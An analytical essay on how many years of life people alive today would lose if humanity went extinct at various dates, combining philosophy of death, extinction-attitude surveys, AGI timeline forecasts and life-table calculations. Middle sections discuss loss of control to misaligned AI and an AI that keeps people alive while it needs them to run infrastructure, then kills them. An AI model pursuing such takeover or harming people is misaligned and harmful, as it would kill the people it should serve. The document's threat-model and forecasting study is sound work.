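According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a reader's notes on Niko Kolodny's comment about the fear of death, Kolodny starts from Scheffler's view that people fear death both because it deprives them of future goods and because it ends their existence. Scheffler also believes that people who never died could not live lives full of value. Kolodny therefore argues that the fear of ceasing to exist cannot be self-interested in the same way as the fear of missing future goods. If he is right, even a strong fear of one's own death is not just concern for one's own benefit.

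Kolodny also suggested a choice that Scheffler includes in a footnote. You can either die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live to old age and have humanity perish when you do. In Scheffler's version, the second option left you alone on Earth, so people might reject it merely to avoid loneliness. Kolodny's version removes that explanation. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner cares enough about what happens after their death to give up years of life for it. An old person who could gain extra years from a hurried and dangerous launch of superintelligence faces a similar choice, but with probabilities instead of certainties.

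A later paper, *Valuing the "afterlife"*, calls Scheffler's comparison between our own deaths and the absence of future people fallacious. The comparison is certainly uneven, because ordinary mortality lets most people live for decades and die at different times, whereas infertility prevents future people from living at all. A fairer comparison would be between two other scenarios. In one, everyone now alive dies tomorrow and a new population replaces them. In the other, everyone now alive lives a full life and nobody follows. Many people would surely prefer the second, which suggests that they do not care more about future strangers than about themselves. Scheffler's weaker claim, that people have a great deal invested in humanity's survival, does not depend on his original comparison.

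### Children alive now and people not yet born

Scheffler deliberately did not centre his argument on children, because he wanted to show that people without children also depend on the future. But for many parents and grandparents, family is the most obvious reason to care about extinction after their own death, and most of the relatives they have in mind are already alive. A grandson who is ten today and would otherwise live to eighty would lose thirty years of life if extinction came in forty years. His grandmother can care about that loss even if she holds a strict person-affecting view and has no interest in humanity's distant future.

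A woman of twenty-five without children might have a daughter in five years. That daughter would be thirty-five when the danger came and would lose forty-five years of life, but she does not exist yet, and whether she will depends partly on her mother's choices. Most people who plan to have children would care about such a danger, just as they care about the schools their children will attend. Scheffler's infertility case is meant to bring out a broader concern, for strangers whom nobody has yet conceived.

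The difference matters a great deal if extinction is forty years away. Suppose again that ages are spread evenly from zero to eighty and everyone dies at eighty. Half the people alive in forty years will be under forty, so they have not been born yet. They would lose sixty years each on average, compared with twenty for the victims who are alive today.

| Time until extinction | Victims not yet born today | Share of the lost years that would be theirs |
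|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | 12% |
| 10 years | 13% | 23% |
| 40 years | 50% | 75% |

If extinction is five or ten years away, concern for people alive today accounts for most of the loss. If it is forty years away, three-quarters of the life lost belongs to people who have not yet been born, even without counting anyone who would have been born after the extinction.

### The paradox of doom

Family ties also affect how people discount the future. In the model from *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner have a selfish person discount for both *m*, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, and *M*, the yearly chance of human extinction. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants also counts births. If *b* is the yearly birth rate, she gives a year *t* years from now a weight of

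(1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 + *b*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*

In a stable population the first two terms cancel, leaving only the risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the future from the point of view of a gene. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so replacing every death with one birth makes up for only part of the loss. Ordinary mortality therefore still causes some discounting, though less than for a selfish person.

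The table shows the weight each approach gives to a year forty years from now, if *m* is 1 per cent and there is no other reason to discount. For the genetic line, births are assumed to offset half of the effect of mortality.

| What counts | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One's own life | 64% | 45% |
| One's genetic line | 79% | 55% |
| One's whole family line | 96% | 67% |

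Raising the extinction risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year reduces every weight by about 30 per cent, however much people love their descendants. This is why believing in the danger paradoxically makes people less willing to pay to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner warn that making people acknowledge the danger could therefore be counterproductive.

Growiec and Prettner make one exception, for a measure that people believe would lower the risk. However, the equations treat *M* as fixed, and they argue for both the paradox and the exception in words.

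One can test the exception by letting the spending change *M*, the yearly risk. For someone who cares about a stable family line and has no other reason to discount, the future is worth 1/*M* years. This is 100 years if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and ten years if it is 10 per cent. The next table shows how many years three measures would add if each permanently lowered the risk.

| Yearly risk without the measure | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by half | Risk falls to 0.01% |
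|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 years | 100 years | 9,900 years |
| 2% | 2.6 years | 50 years | 9,950 years |
| 10% | 0.1 years | 10 years | 9,990 years |

The paradox still appears in the first two columns of results, even though the measure works. Halving a yearly risk of 10 per cent still leaves humanity likely to die out within a few decades, so it achieves less than halving a risk of 1 per cent. Only a measure that removes nearly all the danger becomes more valuable as the danger grows. For a permanent risk, then, the exception is narrower than Growiec and Prettner suggest.

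But a permanent yearly risk poorly describes a single dangerous event in about forty years. Growiec and Prettner show that if people know the date of extinction, the discount rate for the years before it depends only on *m*. Extinction removes all the years that would have followed, but it does not make the years before it count for less.

Now suppose extinction in year forty is only possible, with probability *p*, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives. Reducing *p* by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of the value of everything after that date, whether *p* starts at 10 or 50 per cent. Research that removes a tenth of the risk is worth five times as much when *p* is 50 per cent as when it is 10. So believing the danger is greater strengthens the case for prevention, and the paradox disappears. The paradox could return if every new generation of AI systems brought a similar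 danger, because surviving one would achieve little unless people could also survive the rest.

### What people say about extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the second and third outcomes differed much more than the first and second, because survivors of the second could rebuild civilisation, though he expected most people to disagree.

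Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 per cent of people dying, and 100 per cent dying. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

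Other participants received altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile without killing anyone. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The table gives the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

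| Version | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. Describing a happy future to participants had a large effect on their answers, which suggests that many people care about what extinction would prevent, at least when they are confident that the future would be good.

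Despite the low figures for the plain version, the other participants may still have given humanity's future some weight. Suppose the death of everyone now alive counts as 100 units of harm, and the loss of all later generations adds *F*. The first difference is then 80 and the second is 20 + *F*, so the second is greater only if *F* is above 60. Someone who thought that losing the whole future was half as bad as killing everyone alive (*F* = 50) would still have chosen the first difference.

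The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertility case, but it gives his claim only limited support. In both countries, most people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent sterility was worse than the further step that ended humanity. In the American sample, the share who thought the further step was worse was also not significantly higher than in the plain version. However, Schubert and colleagues asked how bad the outcomes were, whereas Scheffler's claim is about how people would regard their own lives and work in such a world. The catastrophes were also immediate, so participants had no reason to imagine that they would die first.

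In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction within the next hundred years, a period that many of their participants would not outlive. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. Both reasons would apply even if extinction came after one's own death, though people also gave weight to the pain of those killed.

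People called extinction bad but did not rank its prevention first. When Coleman and colleagues asked about prevention on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, while their median estimate of how high the chance would have to be to make prevention the top priority was 30 per cent.

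Coleman and colleagues tried to change this by first asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should come first. This question lowered, from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, the median chance of human extinction at which they thought preventing extinction should come first. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness, they gave extinction no significantly greater priority than other participants did.

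## How soon powerful machine intelligence is expected

The forty-year figure comes from surveys about when machines would match or outperform people, not when extinction might happen. It is also out of date, because a date forty years away in 2011 is only twenty-five years away now.

### Where the forty years came from

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported an informal poll at a conference that January. They asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could take over nearly all human mental work, including work that calls for common sense, social skills or original scientific ideas. The median answer from the thirty-five respondents was 2050, thirty-nine years away. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the respondents were a small, self-selected group.

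Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted answered. The machine they asked about had only to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040. However, two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, including one for researchers committed to building general AI. The 29 respondents from the field's hundred most-cited authors gave a median of 2050.

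The next survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), set a stricter test. It asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of their probabilities reached 50 per cent after forty-five years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey, which gave 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers to the 2016 question with those from 2022 and 2023.

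| Year of survey | Respondents | What the machine must do | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 conference participants | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 AI experts and philosophers | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
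| 2019 | A new group of researchers | Reach human level | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | About 700 researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

The date by which powerful machine intelligence is expected barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task better than people, and the answer was seventeen years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and those answers put the 50 per cent point thirty-four years away. When they asked some researchers about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although a machine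 that does every task better than people should be able to do every job.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is on sale to the public, outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

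The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of powerful machine intelligence before 2100. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we include it, the experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, about thirty years from now.

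The panel answered before AI's most striking successes in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and reports the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

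Todd compared other forecasts with events since early 2025 and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. But many of these forecasts were about test scores and company revenue. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

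Some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

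Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already excels at. Current systems are very good at well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas. Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence they can ask important new questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. A company mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, and does not need a theory of why it works.

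He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an even earlier date. They forecast that in 2027 a company will probably prefer to keep its AI systems that do research over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI.

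The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent.

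Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo expects better AI to speed up research, which will produce still better AI. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but doubts it would continue for long if the supply of computing power and data stayed roughly the same. The need for computing power also weakens Patel's comparison with mathematics. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computing power, but finding out whether a new training method works may take a large and expensive experiment.

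Erdil has also argued that practical tasks and everyday common sense, which people find easy, are harder for AI than mathematics or programming. The 2023 survey gives this view some support, since researchers thought it would take seventeen years before AI could install the wiring in a new house. But they also thought it would take twenty-two years before AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and that estimate was far too long, so their wiring forecast is only weak evidence.

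Another reason for doubt is that solving set problems is different from doing a job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and does not see the progress he describes. He agrees that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and he thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, and on automated research then removing the other limitations.

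A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu in a "patient" camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides the clearest recent evidence that many experts expect a wait of several decades. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, the panel's median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065.

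### From powerful AI to catastrophe

Extinction might not immediately follow the arrival of powerful AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon after human-level AI there would be machines that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Ten years later, Grace and colleagues asked a similar question and got 10 and 60 per cent for the same periods. On the older figures, human-level AI might arrive in 2040 and superintelligence not until nearly 2070, almost sixty years after the survey.

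Most forecasters who expect powerful AI soon also expect this gap to be short. Patel thinks automated research would fit so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards. But even superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone at once. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then. He made this correction after Patel introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years.

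One reason for a delay is that AI may still need people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could sustain and reproduce itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They consider the limits of today's humanoid robots and the importance of unwritten practical knowledge.

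An AI that depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips would have a reason to keep them alive. It might still kill them if it misjudged what it needed or pursued a goal that did not require its own survival. But extinction could come decades after people lost control. If people lost control of AI in 2030 and it killed them in 2066, extinction would be forty years from now, even though the forecasts of early superintelligence had been correct.

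An AI might also become dangerous before it met the strictest definitions in the surveys, because it would not have to be able to do every human job. Being very good at computer hacking, biology or persuading people might be enough.

### The chance that it causes extinction

The surveys also asked how likely AI was to end very badly. For the first four rows of the table, respondents were told to assume that human-level AI would be built. For the last three, they were not, so their answers also reflect any doubt about whether it will be built. "Disempowerment" is short for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which Grace and colleagues counted together with extinction.

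| Year of survey | Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | – | 18% |
| 2016 | Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | – |
| 2019 | Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 2% | – |
| 2023 | Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
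| 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% |

The 18 per cent figure from 2012–13 depends heavily on who answered. The average was 24 per cent among people from the conference on general AI, but 8 per cent among the most-cited authors.

The 2023 answers are also inconsistent. Failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should not be rated more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. But its median estimate was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

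Individual researchers disagreed widely as well. In the 2023 question about good and bad outcomes, about 42 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance, while one in ten gave them at least 25 per cent. Some well-known researchers are much more pessimistic than most of those surveyed. Christiano puts the chance of disaster, which need not mean extinction, at 50 per cent if development goes ahead as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction would be almost certain if people built superintelligence now.

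The chance that AGI arrives by a certain date and eventually causes extinction is the chance that it arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it leads to extinction if it does. Someone who accepts the expert panel's 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to extinction gets 2 per cent (0.4 × 0.05). Someone who thinks the two chances are 90 and 50 per cent gets 45 per cent. Most of this difference comes from the estimates of extinction risk, since the first person would reach only 5 per cent even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2050.

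The two chances may also be connected. If AI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to make it safe, so it is probably more dangerous. An average over all possible arrival dates would then understate the danger from AI that arrives in the next few years.

### Relying on one date

Forecasts of AI have changed greatly within a few years, and sometimes within months. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast about two years after ChatGPT appeared, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about thirty years. His median estimate for full automation is now fourteen years away. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had a model of AI's effect on research. Even the version most favourable to rapid progress gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they inferred three months later from METR's figures.

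Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI became superhuman in 2027. They thought that was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029, and in November he and his colleagues moved the expected date to 2027. Survey forecasts had moved later in the 2010s. According to AI Impacts, the medians in surveys before 2016 ranged from 2035 to 2050, but the most comparable question in 2016 gave 2057, although machine learning had advanced in the meantime.

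Accuracy in short-term predictions alone is not enough to show which long-term forecast to trust. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at a survey in which people predicted AI progress during 2025. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about whether high scores will soon lead to AI that can do everything.

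The date also depends on what people decide to do. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

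A range of dates therefore makes more sense than a single one. Forty years from now is 2066. The expert panel, which is much more cautious than Patel or Lifland, implied about a 60 per cent chance of AGI before then and a 20 per cent chance within thirteen years, when most people now alive would still have much of their lives to lose. Extinction in forty years remains possible, but only if AGI arrives later than the panel thinks likely or the catastrophe comes some time after AGI does.

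## How much of a present-day life is left to lose at each date

Forecasts of powerful machine intelligence range from a few years to several decades, so a person's potential loss has to be calculated for each possible date. The later extinction comes, the more likely she is to have died already, and the fewer years she will have left if she hasn't. The calculations below count only her own lost years, not her concern for anyone else.

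### A formula for the share of life lost

Suppose that everyone faces the same mortality hazard *m* at every age. A person's chance of being alive *t* years from now is then *e*^(−*mt*). If she also has a rate of pure time preference *ρ*, a year of life at that date has a weight today of *e*^(−(*m*+*ρ*)*t*). Her whole remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years, as before. Extinction in year *T* takes away only the years after *T*, which add up to *e*^(−(*m*+*ρ*)*T*)/(*m* + *ρ*). Dividing the loss by the total gives

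share of life lost = *e*^(−(*m* + *ρ*)*T*)

Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40. He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a world life expectancy at birth of about 73 years and rounds the difference to 40. The formula then gives these shares.

| Time until extinction | No discounting | 3% discounting | 7% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 88% | 76% | 62% |
| 10 years | 78% | 58% | 39% |
| 20 years | 61% | 33% | 15% |
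| 40 years | 37% | 11% | 2% |

Without discounting, extinction in forty years would take about 15 of the average person's 40 remaining years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those 40 years are worth 18 today, and it would take two of those 18. If extinction were five years away, even someone who discounts at 7 per cent would lose 62 per cent of the discounted value of her remaining life. Someone who doesn't discount would lose about the same share if extinction were twenty years away.

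### What a constant hazard gets wrong

Growiec and Prettner also assume a constant hazard, which they describe as "not fully realistic". Economists call this the "perpetual youth" model, because the people in it never age. A 100-year-old can expect to live another forty years, the same as a newborn.

Real death rates rise steeply with age. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), an American's chance of dying within a year is about 0.01 per cent at ten, 0.13 per cent at thirty, 0.4 per cent at fifty, 1.8 per cent at seventy and 14 per cent at ninety. The constant rate of 2.5 per cent matches the risk at age 74. Deaths are also becoming more concentrated in old age. The United Nations expects that by the late 2050s more than half of the world's deaths will occur at eighty or over, up from 17 per cent in 1995.

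With a constant hazard, therefore, too many people die over the next few decades and the survivors have too long left to live. These errors partly offset each other. An American of forty has about 41 years left on average. Under the model, she has a 37 per cent chance of being alive in forty years, and would then have another forty years to live. In the life table, she has a 61 per cent chance of reaching eighty, and would then have only 9.4 years left. She would therefore lose an average of 5.7 years if extinction came in forty years, compared with 15 under the model. Jones's typical American, who is forty and dies at exactly eighty, would lose nothing, so that simplification understates the loss.

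### People aged 10, 30, 50 and 70

The American life table for 2024 follows an imaginary group of 100,000 babies who face that year's death rates throughout their lives. Of these, 93,763 reach fifty and 25,811 reach ninety, so the chance that a fifty-year-old will be alive in forty years is 25,811 / 93,763, or 28 per cent. Those who reach ninety live another 119,305 years between them. Dividing this by the 93,763 who reached fifty gives 1.3 years, the average loss for a fifty-year-old if extinction came in forty years.

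The next table repeats this calculation for four ages. Each cell gives the chance of being alive at that date, followed by the average number of years lost. The average includes people who would already have died and so would lose nothing.

| Age today | Extinction in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99%; 64.5 years | over 99%; 59.5 years | 99%; 49.6 years | 94%; 30.2 years |
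| 30 | 99%; 45.3 years | 98%; 40.3 years | 96%; 30.6 years | 80%; 12.7 years |
| 50 | 98%; 27.1 years | 94%; 22.3 years | 83%; 13.3 years | 28%; 1.3 years |
| 70 | 90%; 11.2 years | 76%; 7.1 years | 33%; 1.5 years | almost 0%; 0 years |

If extinction is forty years away, expecting to die first is a good reason for a seventy-year-old to feel personally safe, and a fairly good one for a fifty-year-old. That reasoning fails for a thirty-year-old, who has a four in five chance of still being alive, and for a child, who will almost certainly be alive with decades left to live.

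The argument that people alive today have little left to lose fails for everyone in the table if extinction comes in five or ten years. A seventy-year-old would lose 11 years if it came in five years, nearly as much as a thirty-year-old would lose if it came in forty years. She might reasonably regard this as a smaller loss than a child would suffer, but it is 70 per cent of her remaining life.

A woman of fifty has a 33 per cent chance of reaching ninety, compared with 22 per cent for a man, so extinction in forty years would shorten her life by about 1.6 years on average and his by about 0.9.

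### How much of the world's population will still be alive

The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculated how quickly humanity would disappear if nobody had any more children. Births will continue, but the calculation also shows how many of the people alive today would still be alive at any date, because they are the only people in the scenario. Using United Nations data and holding death rates constant, they found that the 8.2 billion people of 2025 would fall to about 4.6 billion by 2065, so about 56 per cent of present-day people should still be alive in forty years. A separate calculation from US Census Bureau data gave the same percentage.

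We can update this with the United Nations' population figures for July 2026, which Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives by age. Of the 8.3 billion people alive, 61 per cent are under forty. Applying the survival rates that Swanson and Tayman derived from the Census Bureau data to these figures gives the following results.

| Age today | Share of world population | Share of them alive in 40 years |
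|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 32% | 93% |
| 20–39 | 29% | 72% |
| 40–59 | 23% | 20% |
| 60 and over | 15% | 1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 56% |

By the same method, an estimated 96 per cent of people alive today will still be alive in five years, 91 per cent in ten and 81 per cent in twenty. Swanson and Tayman's United Nations figures imply about 86 per cent after twenty years. Of the people alive today who will still be alive in forty years, more than nine in ten are now under forty.

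These survival rates are lower than American ones. About 68 per cent of the world's people in their early thirties would live another forty years, compared with about 76 per cent of Americans of the same age. The earlier table's figures for years lost are therefore somewhat too high for most of the world.

At these rates, people alive today would live about 44 more years on average. Extinction would take away 39 of those years if it came in five years, 34 in ten, 26 in twenty and 12 in forty. As shares of remaining life, these are 89, 78, 59 and 27 per cent, very close to the formula's 88, 78 and 61 per cent for the three earlier dates. The formula is badly off at forty years, giving 37 per cent instead of 27. It is a good guide to what the population as a whole would lose from extinction within the next twenty years, but a poor guide to any particular person's loss.

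Even so, the loss from extinction in forty years would be very large. The 8.3 billion people alive today would lose an average of 12 years each, or about 100 billion years of life in total.

### When the date is uncertain

So far the date has been fixed, but nobody knows it. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that extinction has the same chance *h* of happening in each year that humanity survives. For there to be an even chance that it happens within forty years, *h* must be about 1.7 per cent a year (ln 2 / 40). Averaging the formula over all the possible dates then gives

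expected share of life lost = *h* / (*h* + *m* + *ρ*)

Growiec and Prettner's selfish person adds the yearly chance of extinction to her discount rate. With a mortality hazard of 2.5 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and no risk of extinction, her remaining life is worth 1/0.055, or 18.2 years. A yearly extinction risk of 1.73 per cent reduces this to 1/0.0723, or 13.8 years, a loss of 24 per cent.

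If extinction were certain to come in forty years, she would lose only 11 per cent. Her expected loss is higher when the date is uncertain, because she would lose much more if extinction came early than if it came late. The 16 per cent chance of extinction within ten years accounts for half of the expected loss, and the first twenty years account for about three-quarters. The possibility that extinction comes in eighty years instead of forty does little to offset this, because it can reduce her loss by at most 11 percentage points.

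Uncertainty about the date raises the expected loss more at higher discount rates. At a rate of 7 per cent, the loss rises from 2 to 15 per cent, whereas without discounting it rises only from 37 to 41 per cent. When the median date is near, uncertainty instead slightly reduces the loss, because the date can fall further after the median than before it. With a median of five years and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the loss falls from 76 to 72 per cent.

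A constant yearly chance of extinction makes next year as dangerous as any other, which many people would reject. If there were no danger for ten years and a constant chance after that, with the median still at forty years, the expected loss at a discount rate of 3 per cent would be 17 per cent. If the date were equally likely to fall anywhere between twenty and sixty years from now, the loss would be 13 per cent, hardly more than for a fixed date. The expected loss depends mainly on how much chance one gives to extinction in the next ten or twenty years, and being unsure whether it is thirty or fifty years away makes little difference.

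For older people, the spread of possible dates can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Assuming the American life table, a constant yearly chance of extinction and no discounting, a fifty-year-old would lose 8.2 years on average, compared with 1.3 if the date were fixed at forty years from now. If the first ten years were safe, she would still lose 5.8. A seventy-year-old would lose 2.5 years instead of none. A ten-year-old would lose about 30 years either way, because he has many years of life on both sides of the median date, so the larger losses from early dates and the smaller losses from late ones nearly balance.

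A fifty-year-old who hears that extinction is "about forty years away" may therefore feel safer than she should. If the phrase means that extinction could come at any time, with an even chance by 2066, she has more than six times as much to lose as if it meant exactly 2066.

### Expected years lost

All these figures assume that extinction eventually happens. Multiplying them by the probability that it happens allows for the chance that it doesn't. The table uses an illustrative 10 per cent, without discounting. In the last column, the 10 per cent is the total chance that extinction ever happens, and if it does, its date follows the constant yearly chance described above.

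| Age today | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years | Unknown date, median 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 years | 6.0 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 30 | 4.5 years | 4.0 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 50 | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 70 | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.2 years | 0 | 0.2 years |

The results are proportional to the assumed probability of extinction, so they would be half as large at 5 per cent and five times as large at 50 per cent.

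A 10 per cent chance of extinction forty years from now takes about three years off a ten-year-old's life expectancy and about a month and a half off a fifty-year-old's. For comparison, Arias and colleagues report that American women live 4.9 years longer than American men on average, and that life expectancy in the United States rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. The fifty-year-old could fairly call her loss negligible, but the ten-year-old could not, even if he cared only about himself.

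### Whether discounting or mortality matters more

In the formula, mortality and discounting each multiply the loss by a separate factor. Over forty years, a mortality hazard of 2.5 per cent reduces the loss to 37 per cent, and a discount rate of 3 per cent reduces it to 30 per cent. A discount rate of 2.5 per cent would have the same effect as mortality. On its own, a discount rate of 7 per cent leaves only 6 per cent of the loss, while HM Treasury's rate of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference leaves 82 per cent.

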